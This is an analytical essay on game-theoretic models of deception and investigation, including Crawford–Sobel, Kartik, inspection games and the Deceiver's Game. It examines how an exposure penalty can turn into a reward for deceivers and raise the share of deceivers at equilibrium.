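# Penalties for exposure in deception games: when successful concealment pays

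## The parts of a deception game with investigators

A deception game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one party can profit by giving another a false belief. Such models are part of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists have used them to study tax returns, company accounts and courtroom testimony. Computer scientists have used them to study phishing emails and honeypots, which are decoy machines that network defenders set up to attract intruders. Many of the models include somebody who can check on the deceiver, and some attach a penalty to exposure. In several of these models, a bigger penalty does not reduce deception, and in some, a deceiver who hides well is better off because of the penalty.

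The deceiver is on one side of the game. On the other is the investigator, an agent who is honest and pays to check what others say. Most of the models with whole populations also have truth-tellers, who are honest but never check anyone, and who are therefore the deceiver's natural prey. Five quantities do most of the work:

- The gain from deception (β) is what a deceiver wins from an honest agent who does not check.
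- The cost of deception (θ) is what the deceiver spends on deceiving, whether or not anyone exposes it.
- The cost of investigation (γ) is what an investigator spends on checking.
- The detection probability (d) is the chance that an investigation exposes a deceiver who is in fact deceiving.
- The fine (F) is a fixed loss that falls on an exposed deceiver.

### From costless talk to detectable lies

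Theorists added these quantities to their models gradually. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender who passes a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying and the receiver cannot detect a lie, a setting economists call cheap talk. When the two sides' interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

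Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The model reduces to cheap talk when the cost is zero and comes close to truth-telling when it is very high. In between, nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claims. Kartik suggests that the cost could represent the labour of falsifying figures, a dislike of lying, or random audits with penalties for those who fail them. On the audit reading, the cost of a lie is the chance of detection times the penalty, or dF in the notation above. Combining the two into a single number works while d is fixed, but it leaves out a lot once deceivers can work to lower d or investigators can change how often they look.

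Later models treat detection as a separate event. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, gives the receiver a known probability of noticing that a claim is false, and finds that fully honest communication becomes possible even when the receiver catches fewer than half of all lies, provided the two sides' interests are close enough. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, use a detector that also raises some false alarms. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a sender who fixes in advance how often to lie and lies more as detection improves. None of these three models contains a fine, so detection hurts the sender only by changing what the receiver believes. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, come closer to the full set of parts by counting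 legal penalties among the costs of deception and letting the deceived party investigate and collect noisy evidence.

### When deceiving pays

Take one deceiver whom an investigator is certain to check. With probability 1 − d the check fails and the deceiver keeps the gain. With probability d the check succeeds, in which case the deceiver loses the gain and pays the fine. The cost of deceiving is gone either way. On average the deceiver earns

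(1 − d)β − dF − θ.

If honesty earns nothing, deceiving pays when

(1 − d)β > dF + θ.

Suppose the gain β is 10, the cost of deceiving θ is 1 and the fine F is 12. If the detection probability d is 0.5, the deceiver collects 5 on average, loses 6 in fines and spends 1, for a net loss of 2. If the deceiver learns to conceal its deception better and d drops to 0.2, the average takings rise to 8 and the expected fine falls to 2.4, so the deceiver makes a profit of 4.6 even though the fine is still 12. Deception is profitable when d is below (β − θ)/(β + F), which is 9/22 here, or about 41 per cent.

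Checking only some of the time has the same effect as using a weaker check. If checks succeed half the time but happen on only 40 per cent of occasions, the overall chance of exposure is again 0.2.

The condition depends on two assumptions that not every model shares. The first is that an exposed deceiver forfeits the gain. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) let the offender keep the gain and only subtract the penalty. With the numbers above, the loss of 2 at d = 0.5 would become a profit of 3, and investigators would have to detect deception more than 75 per cent of the time to deter it. The second assumption is that investigators never punish the innocent. If they wrongly fined 30 per cent of the honest agents they checked, those agents would lose 3.6 on average, more than the expected loss of 2 from deceiving.

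### Three claims about penalties

It is tempting to read the move from −2 to 4.6 as proof that penalties reward good concealment. They may, but this example doesn't show it. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

1. A penalty leaves a concealed deceiver unharmed.
2. A penalty makes concealment worth more.
3. A penalty makes the concealed deceiver better off than it would be if there were no penalty.

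Almost by definition, a penalty does not harm a perfectly concealed deceiver. If d is zero, the fine drops out of the formula, and the deceiver earns 9 whether the fine is 12 or 12,000.

The penalty also makes concealment worth more in this game. Cutting d from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the deceiver's payoff by 6.6 with the fine, but would have raised it by only 3, from 4 to 7, without it. In general, lowering the detection probability by some amount raises the payoff by that amount times β + F, so a larger fine gives the deceiver a stronger reason to invest in hiding. The fine still leaves the deceiver worse off, since at d = 0.2 it earns 4.6 with the fine and would earn 7 without it.

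The claim that the penalty leaves the concealed deceiver better off is much the strongest of the three, and the break-even formula rules it out so long as everything else stays the same. Each extra unit of fine lowers the deceiver's payoff by d. The best the deceiver can hope for is d = 0, where the fine makes no difference at all. So the claim needs a further mechanism. Either the penalty enters the payoffs as something other than a fixed loss, or it changes how somebody else behaves. Investigators might check less often, for instance, or honest agents might become more trusting because they know that deceivers face a fine. Suppose the extra trust raises the gain from 10 to 14. At d = 0.2 the deceiver now earns 11.2 − 2.4 − 1 = 7.8, which beats the 7 it would earn in a world with no fine and warier victims. I have no reason to think 14 is realistic, and

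 the figure serves only to show the test that any such mechanism must pass when the fine is a fixed loss: its benefit to the deceiver has to exceed the expected fine, dF.

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) and several other works build the penalty into a wider game, but a simpler case shows that a penalty can help the party it falls on. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) penalizes a sender separately for lying, meaning a departure from the literal truth, and for deceiving, meaning that the receiver ends up with a wrong belief. When the penalty for deceiving is moderate, the sender prefers a higher penalty for lying. The receiver expects exaggeration and discounts it, so on average the sender gains nothing from exaggerating but is still penalized for it. In the simplest version of the model, with no penalty for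 deceiving, doubling the penalty rate for lying halves the exaggeration. Since the penalty at a given rate grows with the square of the exaggeration, the sender's total penalty also halves. This benefit is not really a reward for concealment, because the receiver is not fooled on average. A higher penalty for deceiving always hurts the sender.

### How the players choose

So far the detection probability and the rate of checking have been fixed numbers. In a game, investigators also choose, and their best choice depends on what the deceiver does. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) explains that an inspector prefers to inspect violators and leave the law-abiding alone, while the other side prefers to violate only when no inspection is coming. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable, and the equilibrium is mixed, with each side randomising so that the other is indifferent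 between its options. Suppose that every check on a deceiver exposes the deception, that each check lowers the investigator's payoff by 1, and that catching a deceiver raises it by 4. The investigator is then indifferent when the other side deceives a quarter of the time, and the deceiver from the earlier example is indifferent when checks come 9 times in 22.

An investigator can do better by committing to a rate of checking, which means fixing it in advance and keeping to it. If the investigator in this example commits to checking 42 per cent of the time, deceiving loses the other side 0.24 on average, so it stays honest. But checking an honest opponent wastes money, so the investigator will be tempted to stop, and announcing the rate works only if the other side believes the checks will continue. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership.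 In von Stengel's model, where an inspector must spread a few inspections over many periods, committing to the same random schedule as before is enough to keep the other side acting legally for as long as inspections remain.

Models of whole populations usually use imitation dynamics, in which agents copy strategies that earn more, instead of assuming that anyone calculates an equilibrium. If truth-tellers earn 0 and deceivers earn 4.6, a truth-teller who compares earnings with a deceiver is likely to switch, and deception spreads. Ishikawa and Fontanari let an agent switch only when its peer did better, with a probability proportional to the gap in earnings. Song and colleagues also let agents copy a worse-performing peer by mistake. At their settings, an agent copies a peer who is 0.1 ahead about 73 per cent of the time, and a peer who is 0.1 behind about 27 per cent of the time. In these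 models, a strategy of deceiving a quarter of the time corresponds to a population in which a quarter of the agents deceive. The mix at which all strategies earn the same is the balance point, though a population need not settle there.

It also matters whether agents care about absolute or relative payoffs. An absolute payoff is what an agent itself wins or loses. A relative payoff is how much better it does than its opponent, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A deceiver that gives up 3 to make its opponent lose 5, and takes nothing for itself, has an absolute payoff of −3 and a relative payoff of +2. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Sarkadi and Lewis, which found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others. Evolutionarily stable means that rare alternatives cannot displace deception once it is common. Song and colleagues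 add that deceivers who will harm others even at a loss to themselves are probably impossible to deter.

Relative payoffs also count one player's costs as the other's gains. In the Deceiver's Game, which Song and colleagues use, a truth-teller who meets an investigator scores γ only because the investigator has spent γ on a check that found nothing. This matters a great deal when a modeller builds the penalty for exposure from those same costs.

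## The Deceiver's Game and a penalty that changes sign

The Deceiver's Game has a penalty of this kind. Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) introduced the game in *The Triangles of Dishonesty* as a model of dishonest communication among agents. Song and colleagues reprint its payoffs under the name Deceiver's Game X, and the payoffs below follow their version.

A deceiver in this game may pass on something false, something true or anything in between, as long as the other agent ends up with a false belief. An accountant who misleads investors with carefully chosen true figures would count as a deceiver. Researchers on dishonest agents usually distinguish between kinds of dishonesty. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in separating liars, who know that what they say is untrue, from bullshitters, who lack the knowledge to support what they say.

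### The payoffs, pair by pair

Each row of the table gives one agent's payoffs against the opponents listed across the top. The exposure coefficient (ε) scales the penalty for exposure, and setting it to zero removes the penalty.

| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | β − θ | (1 − ε)(γ − θ) |
| Truth-teller | θ − β | 0 | γ |
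| Investigator | (1 − ε)(θ − γ) | −γ | 0 |

These payoffs are relative, so two agents with the same strategy each score 0. A deceiver who meets a truth-teller gains β but loses θ by deceiving, so it scores β − θ and the truth-teller scores −(β − θ). A truth-teller who meets an investigator scores γ, because the investigator loses that amount on an unnecessary check.

When a deceiver meets an investigator and the penalty ε is zero, deceiving lowers the deceiver's payoff by θ and investigating lowers the investigator's by γ. Song and colleagues assume that investigation is perfectly reliable, so the deceiver is exposed and gets none of the gain β, even without a penalty. The deceiver therefore finishes γ − θ ahead of the investigator, or behind if θ is larger than γ.

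Spending more does not improve the investigator's check, which never fails, or make the deceiver more convincing or harder to catch. When ε is zero, each extra unit of spending puts the spender one unit further behind.

Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception is stable only among agents who compare themselves with others, and an example with invented absolute payoffs shows why this might be so. Let β be 0.5 and θ be 0.1, and suppose that deceivers win nothing from each other and that victims lose nothing. In a population of deceivers, a lone truth-teller earns 0 while everyone around it loses 0.1, so agents who look only at their own payoffs have a reason to become honest. On relative payoffs, the truth-teller trails every deceiver it meets by 0.4, while the deceivers draw with one another, so they have no reason to switch. If truth-tellers instead lost more than 0.1 when deceived, deception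 would be stable on absolute payoffs too.

### Three regimes without a penalty

Song and colleagues take their standard values from Sarkadi and Lewis, with a gain from deception of 0.5 and a cost of investigation of 0.25. They then switch off the penalty and try three costs of deception. The table gives the payoff of the first agent named in each column.

| Cost of deception (θ) | Deceiver against truth-teller | Deceiver against investigator | Truth-teller against investigator |
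|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

When θ is 0.1, deceiving carries a smaller deduction from the payoff than investigating, and deceivers beat both truth-tellers and investigators. Whatever one agent gains another loses, so if everyone meets everyone, the population's average payoff is always zero and deceivers always average more than that. But they don't always have the highest average. In a population of 90 per cent investigators, with the rest split evenly, truth-tellers average 0.205 and deceivers 0.155, because a truth-teller does better than a deceiver against an investigator. That lead disappears as the share of investigators falls, since deceivers beat truth-tellers.

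When θ is 0.4, the game works like rock, paper, scissors. Deceivers do well among truth-tellers. Investigators do well among deceivers, because they lose 0.25 while the deceivers lose 0.4. Truth-tellers do well among investigators, because they are just as honest but lose nothing to checking. In Song and colleagues' simulations at this setting, the mix of strategies kept cycling and never settled, whether agents met everyone, only their neighbours on a grid, or their contacts in a network where a few agents have very many connections.

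When θ is 0.6, deception loses more than it can gain, and truth-tellers now beat both investigators and deceivers. Investigators still beat deceivers by a wide margin, but truth-tellers beat them without giving up any payoff to do so.

The boundaries between the regimes lie where the cost of deception, θ, equals the cost of investigation, γ (0.25 here), and where θ equals the gain from deception (0.5). The rock-paper-scissors regime lies between these boundaries, so it exists only if γ is less than the gain from a successful deception. If γ were 0.6, deceivers would beat both other types at any θ below 0.5, and truth-tellers would beat both at any θ above 0.5. Lowering γ widens the rock-paper-scissors regime by moving its lower boundary down. With γ at 0.05, for example, investigators beat deceivers even when θ is only 0.1. Investigators never beat both other types, because they score γ less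 than truth-tellers whenever investigation has a cost.

### From penalty to refund

The exposure penalty affects only one of the three pairings. Song and colleagues write the deceiver's payoff against an investigator as

γ − θ − ε(γ − θ),

which simplifies to the (1 − ε)(γ − θ) in the table. The exposure term is the last part, −ε(γ − θ).

Suppose ε is 0.4. If the deceiver has spent 0.1, γ − θ is 0.15, so the term subtracts 0.06 and cuts the deceiver's lead from 0.15 to 0.09, as one would expect of a penalty. If the deceiver has spent 0.4, γ − θ is −0.15, and subtracting 40 per cent of that adds 0.06. The deceiver's loss shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09, and the investigator who exposed it wins less than it would without the term. A fixed fine of 0.06 would have increased the loss to 0.21.

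The term expands to εθ − εγ, so the deceiver gets back a fraction ε of its own spending and loses the same fraction of the investigator's. With ε = 0.4 and γ = 0.25, the deceiver loses 0.10 whatever it spends, but it gets back 0.04 at θ = 0.1 and 0.16 at θ = 0.4. If both sides have spent 0.25, the two amounts cancel and exposure carries no penalty, however large ε is.

Split up like this, the term has a fairly natural interpretation if θ is mostly effort put into hiding and γ is effort put into looking. The damage from exposure then grows with the effort of looking and shrinks with the effort of hiding. Some real cases are somewhat similar. For example, a company that has spent heavily on lawyers and tidy records may well come out of an inquiry in better shape than one that hasn't. On this view, a deceiver who puts in more effort than the investigator has concealed its deception well, and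 the extra 0.06 is its reward.

This story supports a penalty that good concealment can reduce to zero, but the exposure term can go past zero and become a reward. If the term stopped at zero, a deceiver who had spent 0.4 would lose 0.15 to an investigator at every value of ε. Song and colleagues call the term an exposure penalty throughout and do not discuss its change of sign.

### Testing the reward reading

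The next table gives the deceiver's payoff against an investigator, with γ still at 0.25.

| Exposure coefficient (ε) | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

An ε below 1 shrinks the winner's margin but never changes who wins. A deceiver who outspends the investigator still loses, but by less. At ε = 1 the encounter is a draw, whatever either side has spent. Above 1 the outcome reverses, so the deceiver who outspends the investigator wins and the one who spent just 0.1 loses. Song and colleagues simulate the penalty at θ = 0.4 with ε values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, all below 1. Their main text sets no upper limit on ε, so the game's definition allows the reversal.

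A deceiver can profit by outspending the investigator on concealment only when the penalty coefficient ε is above 1. Below 1, any reward for concealment is smaller than the extra spending. With no penalty, a deceiver who spends an extra 0.1 ends up 0.1 worse off against an investigator, and at ε = 0.4 it ends up 0.06 worse off. At that value, the deceiver who spent 0.4 and lost by 0.09 could have drawn by spending 0.25, or won by 0.09 by spending 0.1. At ε = 1.4, the extra 0.1 leaves the deceiver 0.04 better off. So the side that spends less wins when ε is below 1, and the side that spends more wins when it is above 1.

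Even then, the extra spending has to raise a deceiver's total payoff across all the agents it meets. Suppose ε were 1.4 and one deceiver could choose its own θ, which the game does not allow. By raising its spending from 0.1 to 0.4, it would gain 0.12 against each investigator and lose 0.3 against each truth-teller. Counting only its meetings with honest agents, it would gain overall if more than about 71 per cent of those agents were investigators.

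The reversal above 1 also rearranges the regimes:

- At θ = 0.1, investigators now beat deceivers, and the deceivers' clean sweep turns into rock, paper, scissors.
- At θ = 0.4, where there used to be a cycle, deceivers now beat both of the others.
- At θ = 0.6, truth-tellers beat both of the others, as before.

A modeller who raised ε above 1 to represent a severe penalty would therefore curb low-cost deception but let deceivers with moderate costs win. No value of ε makes truth-tellers beat everyone while deception still costs less than it gains, because the exposure term doesn't apply when a deceiver meets a truth-teller, and the deceiver still wins that encounter by β − θ.

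When the penalty coefficient ε is below 1, it matters mainly to investigators, because deceivers are the only opponents they beat. At θ = 0.4 and with no penalty, an investigator breaks even if it meets about 1.7 deceivers for every truth-teller. It needs about 2.8 at ε = 0.4 and about 8.3 at ε = 0.8. A higher "penalty for exposure" makes exposing this deceiver less rewarding for the investigator, so ε can shift the mix of a population without changing who beats whom.

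### What is missing is a chance of escape

In the Deceiver's Game, concealment cannot lower the probability of detection. Every deceiver who meets an investigator is exposed, including the one whose loss shrinks to 0.09, whereas the evidence in Zhang and Zhu's game is noisy. If the penalty benefits this deceiver, it does so after the deceiver has spent a lot of money and been caught.

One can still ask how much real concealment the exposure term is worth. Leave ε at zero and let checks succeed with probability d. When a check fails, the deceiver keeps β, so its average payoff against an investigator becomes

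(1 − d)β + γ − θ.

At θ = 0.4, a detection probability of 0.88 gives the deceiver −0.09, the same as a perfect check with ε at 0.4. The exposure term therefore helps this deceiver as much as a 12 per cent chance of escaping detection. Setting ε to 1 would help as much as a 30 per cent chance, and setting it to 1.4 as much as a 42 per cent chance.

The equivalence fails at θ = 0.1, where an ε of 0.4 lowers the deceiver's payoff from 0.15 to 0.09. A fixed fine of 0.06 would have the same effect, but no detection probability would, because a chance of escape can only help a deceiver. The same coefficient therefore acts like a fine when the deceiver's costs are low and like a check that sometimes misses deception when they are high.

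The value of a chance of escape and the exposure term also respond differently to the size of the prize. If β rose from 0.5 to 1, a 12 per cent chance of escape would be worth 0.12 to the deceiver instead of 0.06, because it would have more to keep. The exposure term would stay at 0.06, since it depends only on what the two sides have spent. Song and colleagues list fallible verification among the extensions they want. With it, θ could lower the chance of detection, and the modeller would not have to use a deceiver's spending to infer that it was well concealed.

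## How the form of the penalty changes the number of deceivers

In a population, an agent's payoff also depends on how often it meets each kind of opponent. When θ lies between γ and β and ε is below 1, deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators and investigators beat deceivers, as in rock-paper-scissors. The balance point of this regime shows which way a penalty shifts the mix of strategies. The formula and shares below are calculated from the payoffs that Song and colleagues publish, not taken from their simulations.

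### Finding the balance point

Let D, T and I stand for the shares of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, and suppose that everyone meets everyone. Their average payoffs are:

- Deceiver: (β − θ)T − (1 − ε)(θ − γ)I
- Truth-teller: γI − (β − θ)D
- Investigator: (1 − ε)(θ − γ)D − γT

Because the population as a whole averages zero, three strategies that earn the same must each earn zero. Setting the three lines to zero gives

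D : T : I = γ : (1 − ε)(θ − γ) : (β − θ).

The terms on the right add up to β − ε(θ − γ), so the share of deceivers is

γ / (β − ε(θ − γ)).

At the standard values (β = 0.5, γ = 0.25, θ = 0.4) and with no penalty, the ratio of deceivers to truth-tellers to investigators is 0.25 : 0.15 : 0.10, or 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

With no penalty, the formula for the number of deceivers reduces to γ/β, which doesn't depend on the cost of deception. In the next table, one quantity changes at a time and ε stays at zero.

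| Change from the standard values | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Deception costs less (θ = 0.3) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Deception costs more (θ = 0.45) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Investigation costs less (γ = 0.1) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Deception gains more (β = 1) | 25% | 15% | 60% |

Deducting more from players' payoffs for deceiving does not change the number of deceivers. It only turns investigators into truth-tellers. Deducting less for investigating reduces deception, and so, oddly, does increasing the reward for deceiving.

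These results make more sense from the position of an honest agent deciding whether to investigate. Against an honest opponent of either kind, investigating leaves the agent γ worse off than truth-telling. Against a deceiver, the investigator scores θ − γ and the truth-teller scores θ − β, so investigating is better by β − γ. The deceiver's spending, θ, adds equally to both scores and cancels out. At the standard values, investigating loses 0.25 against honest opponents and gains 0.25 against deceivers, so the two strategies do equally well when half the population deceives. Investigators would do better to stop checking if there were fewer deceivers than that, and truth-tellers would do better to start if there were more.

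The share of deceivers depends on what makes the two honest strategies earn the same, so a change that affects only deceivers' payoffs cannot move it. Such a change moves the share of investigators instead, because that share depends on what makes deceivers and truth-tellers earn the same. If the change lowers deceivers' payoffs, fewer investigators are enough to keep deceivers from earning more than truth-tellers.

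The same thing happens in other games with this circular structure. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, gives a general formula for three strategies that beat one another in a circle. Each strategy's share is proportional to the rate at which the strategy it beats wins against the third. The review describes a model of an election in which each of three candidates takes voters from one rival and loses them to the other. If the mass media support one candidate, the rival who takes that candidate's voters benefits. The review also cites games in which people can cooperate, cheat or stay out, and where a higher reward for cheating leads to fewer cheats. The same applies to the deceivers in the last row of the table, because a bigger prize for deceiving makes investigation more worthwhile.

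### More penalty, more deceivers

The exposure term does change the honest agent's decision, because it reduces what an investigator wins from a deceiver. At ε = 0.4 the investigator wins 0.09 instead of 0.15. A truth-teller would still lose 0.10 to a deceiver, so investigating is now only 0.19 better than telling the truth in that case, while it still loses 0.25 against everyone else. The exposure term therefore raises the number of deceivers needed to make investigating worthwhile.

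| Exposure coefficient (ε) | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 8% | 26% |

A larger "penalty" raises the share of deceivers up to ε = 1, where the formula gives about 71 per cent deceivers and 29 per cent investigators, with no truth-tellers.

Each row has 2.5 deceivers for every investigator. The exposure term doesn't appear in a truth-teller's payoff, and a truth-teller breaks even only if its wins against investigators, at 0.25 each, make up for its losses to deceivers, at 0.10 each. So when the number of deceivers rises, the number of investigators rises in proportion, and the number of truth-tellers falls.

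Setting ε = 0.4 softens the deceiver's loss and cuts the investigator's win, but only the smaller win increases the number of deceivers. If ε only softened the loss, deceivers would stay at 50 per cent and investigators would rise to 23 per cent, since it would take more of them to hold deception back.

With an exposure term, the cost of deception also affects the share of deceivers. At ε = 0.4, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.45 increases that share from 52 to 60 per cent. A deceiver who has spent more gets a larger refund, which increases the investigator's loss. Cheaper investigation still reduces the share of deceivers, but less than it does without an exposure term. With γ at 0.1 and θ back at 0.4, the share is 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the exposure term.

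However, more deceivers need not mean more successful deception. Deceivers succeed only when they meet truth-tellers, and few truth-tellers remain at high ε. If agents meet at random at the balance point, a deceiver faces a truth-teller in 30 per cent of meetings with no penalty, 23 per cent at ε = 0.4 and 10 per cent at ε = 0.8. Each remaining truth-teller is worse off, since its chance of meeting a deceiver rises from 50 to 66 per cent. The exposure term therefore makes deception worse if one counts deceivers, but not if one counts victims.

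### Two ways to write a fine

If an ordinary fine F of 0.1 replaces the exposure term, the deceiver gets −0.25 against an investigator instead of −0.15. The effect on the population depends on how the investigator's payoff changes.

If the investigator collects the fine, so that its payoff rises by the same 0.1, the share of deceivers becomes

γ / (β + F),

or about 42 per cent. Truth-tellers also make up about 42 per cent and investigators about 17 per cent. The fine makes investigation more rewarding, so honest agents are willing to check even when deceivers are scarcer. The exposure term at ε = 0.4 fits the same formula with a fine of −0.06, meaning that each investigator hands 0.06 to the deceiver it has just caught.

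If the deceiver pays a fine of 0.1 that nobody collects, the honest agent's decision is the same as it was without a fine. Deceivers stay at 50 per cent, truth-tellers rise to 33 per cent, and investigators fall from 20 to about 17 per cent. The harsher punishment leads agents to check less. Models with one inspector and one suspect give a matching result.

In a game of relative payoffs, the effect of a fine depends only partly on who receives the money. If an investigator cares only about its lead over the deceiver, a fine that nobody collects still increases that lead by 0.1 and lowers deception to 42 per cent. If the investigator keeps the fine, its lead grows by 0.2, because the deceiver loses 0.1 and the investigator gains 0.1, and deception falls to about 36 per cent. The fine leaves deception at 50 per cent only if investigators get no benefit from someone else's loss. This assumption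 seems more natural for a salaried auditor or a fact-checker, but it departs from the Deceiver's Game as published.

Both fines look worse if we count victims instead of deceivers. A deceiver faces a truth-teller in about 35 per cent of meetings if the fine counts for the investigator and 33 per cent if it doesn't, up from 30 per cent with no fine. In both cases there are fewer investigators and more unguarded truth-tellers. A large enough reduction in the cost of investigation lowers the share of such meetings, to 24 per cent with γ at 0.1 and no penalty.

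### When the balance point is a forecast

The replicator equation is the standard way to find out whether a population reaches its balance point. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes it as a selection process in which successful strategies spread. Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. At the standard values, when the population is split equally among the three strategies, the average payoff is −0.017 for deceivers, 0.05 for truth-tellers and −0.033 for investigators, so truth-tellers spread at first, followed by deceivers and then investigators.

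Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that if such a game is zero-sum and has three strategies, all present at the balance point, the population keeps returning to where it began. The exposure term changes the size of the wins and losses but keeps the game zero-sum, so the cycles persist at every ε below 1. When ε is above 1 and θ = 0.4, deceivers beat both other types and no balance point includes all three. Boone and Piliouras's theorem then implies that truth-tellers and investigators die out.

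The share of deceivers can vary widely over a cycle. Szabó and Fáth give a quantity that stays constant around each cycle. For the Deceiver's Game, it is the product of D, T and I, each raised to the power of its own term in the ratio above. This implies that, from a start at equal thirds, the share of deceivers ranges from about 32 to 68 per cent with no penalty. From this start, a penalty of ε = 0.4 raises the peak to about 78 per cent but hardly changes the low point, which is about 33 per cent.

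The shares in such a cycle may differ from the balance point at any given moment, but Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat show in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics* that their average over time approaches it in games of this kind. The rise from 50 to 57 per cent is therefore a forecast of how common deceivers will be on average, provided that agents switch strategies as the replicator equation assumes.

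The forecast fails when deceivers pay a fine that nobody receives. For three strategies that beat one another in a circle, Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test that compares the product of the three wins with the product of the three losses. Deceivers win 0.10 from truth-tellers, truth-tellers win 0.25 from investigators, and investigators win 0.15 from deceivers. The corresponding losses are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25, the last being larger than the investigators' win because of the fine. The losses have the larger product, so the cycles widen until the population swings from nearly all deceivers to nearly all investigators to nearly all truth-tellers. Hofbauer and colleagues note that long-run averages need not approach the balance point in this case. Investigation still breaks even when 50 per cent of the population are deceivers, but that figure is a poor guide to how many deceivers there will be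 at any time.

A reward paid to investigators from outside the game, with no fine for deceivers, has the opposite effect. A reward of 0.1 makes the wins larger than the losses, and the population spirals in towards a balance point with 42 per cent deceivers, 38 per cent truth-tellers and 20 per cent investigators. In this model, the reward reduces deception as much as a fine that the investigator collects, and it also steadies the population.

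### What happens in simulations

Song and colleagues simulated the exposure term at ε values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, using populations of 900 agents and the same three patterns of contact as in their runs without a penalty. The cycles persisted throughout. As ε rose, they moved away from truth-tellers and towards the side of the diagram where the population consists of deceivers and investigators. The balance point moves in the same direction, because the share of truth-tellers falls while the ratio of deceivers to investigators stays fixed.

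The agreement is only about direction. Song and colleagues report no average shares for these runs, and there are reasons to expect them to differ from 52, 57 and 66 per cent. Their agents add up payoffs over all their opponents before comparing themselves with a peer. When everyone meets everyone, an agent that is ahead by 0.001 per opponent is ahead by about 0.9 in total, and at their settings a peer comparing payoffs with it will copy it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that when imitation is this sensitive, only the order of the payoffs matters, so an agent is about as likely to copy a peer who is slightly ahead as one who is far ahead. In the replicator equation, larger gaps cause faster switching, and the result about long-run averages relies on this. The balance point is the same under either rule.

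On a grid, an agent's neighbours matter more than the population's overall mix. Szabó and Fáth report that on large square grids, different regions go through the cycle out of step, so the overall shares of the strategies vary little. In the symmetrical version of the game, the whole population begins to swing together once agents meet a random stranger instead of a neighbour about 2 per cent of the time. Above about 17 per cent, the swings grow until one strategy takes over. The cycles on Song and colleagues' grid may therefore be partly due to its small size, because 900 agents leave little room for separate regions. But the indirect effect of helping or hurting one strategy seems to persist on grids. In simulations that Szabó and Fáth describe, when one strategy spreads faster, the strategy that preys on it again benefits.

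Traulsen and Hauert show that chance, which the replicator equation ignores, makes the closed cycles in a finite population drift outwards until a strategy disappears. Song and colleagues prevent this by letting agents occasionally switch to a random strategy. When they turned off these switches and ran the grid at ε = 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the population typically cycled for a while and then ended up with a single strategy.

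A strategy can be the most common at the balance point and still die out. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, simulated three species that replace one another in a circle, where any individual could meet any other. In large populations, the species that replaced its prey most slowly almost always outlived the others. Its predator is rare at the balance point and usually goes extinct first, which leaves the slow species with only its prey to beat. This matches an experiment on three strains of *E. coli*, in which the slowest strain survived.

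In the Deceiver's Game with no penalty, deceivers are the slow species because they win only 0.10 from truth-tellers. Investigators, who prey on deceivers, are the rarest type at the balance point. If investigators disappear first, deceivers then eliminate the truth-tellers. Once ε passes one third, investigators win less than 0.10 from each deceiver and become the slow species. Truth-tellers are then the rarest type, and if they disappear first, investigators eliminate the deceivers. If agents replaced one another at rates proportional to these payoffs, an ε of 0.4 would therefore raise the average share of deceivers while the cycles lasted. However, it would also make investigators the most likely type to survive once the cycles ended.

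## What happens when investigators respond to the penalty

In the Deceiver's Game, a fine that no one receives leaves the number of deceivers unchanged and turns some investigators back into truth-tellers. The inspection game, an older and simpler model, gives much the same result with only two players, one who may break a rule and an inspector who may check. Political scientists and economists have argued about this game for decades because it implies that harsher punishment does not reduce crime.

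### Why the fine drops out

Let g be the gain from breaking the rule and F the fine, with F larger than g. In the usual version, the rule-breaker keeps the gain even when caught, so violating earns g − F if the inspector checks and g otherwise. Obeying earns nothing. A check costs the inspector k and always uncovers a violation if there is one. Uncovering a violation earns the inspector a reward r, which is larger than k. Here g and k correspond to β and γ in the Deceiver's Game, but the payoffs are absolute.

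If the inspector checks with probability y, violating earns g − yF on average. The potential rule-breaker is indifferent between violating and obeying when

y = g/F.

If that player violates with probability x, a check earns xr − k on average, and the inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when

x = k/r.

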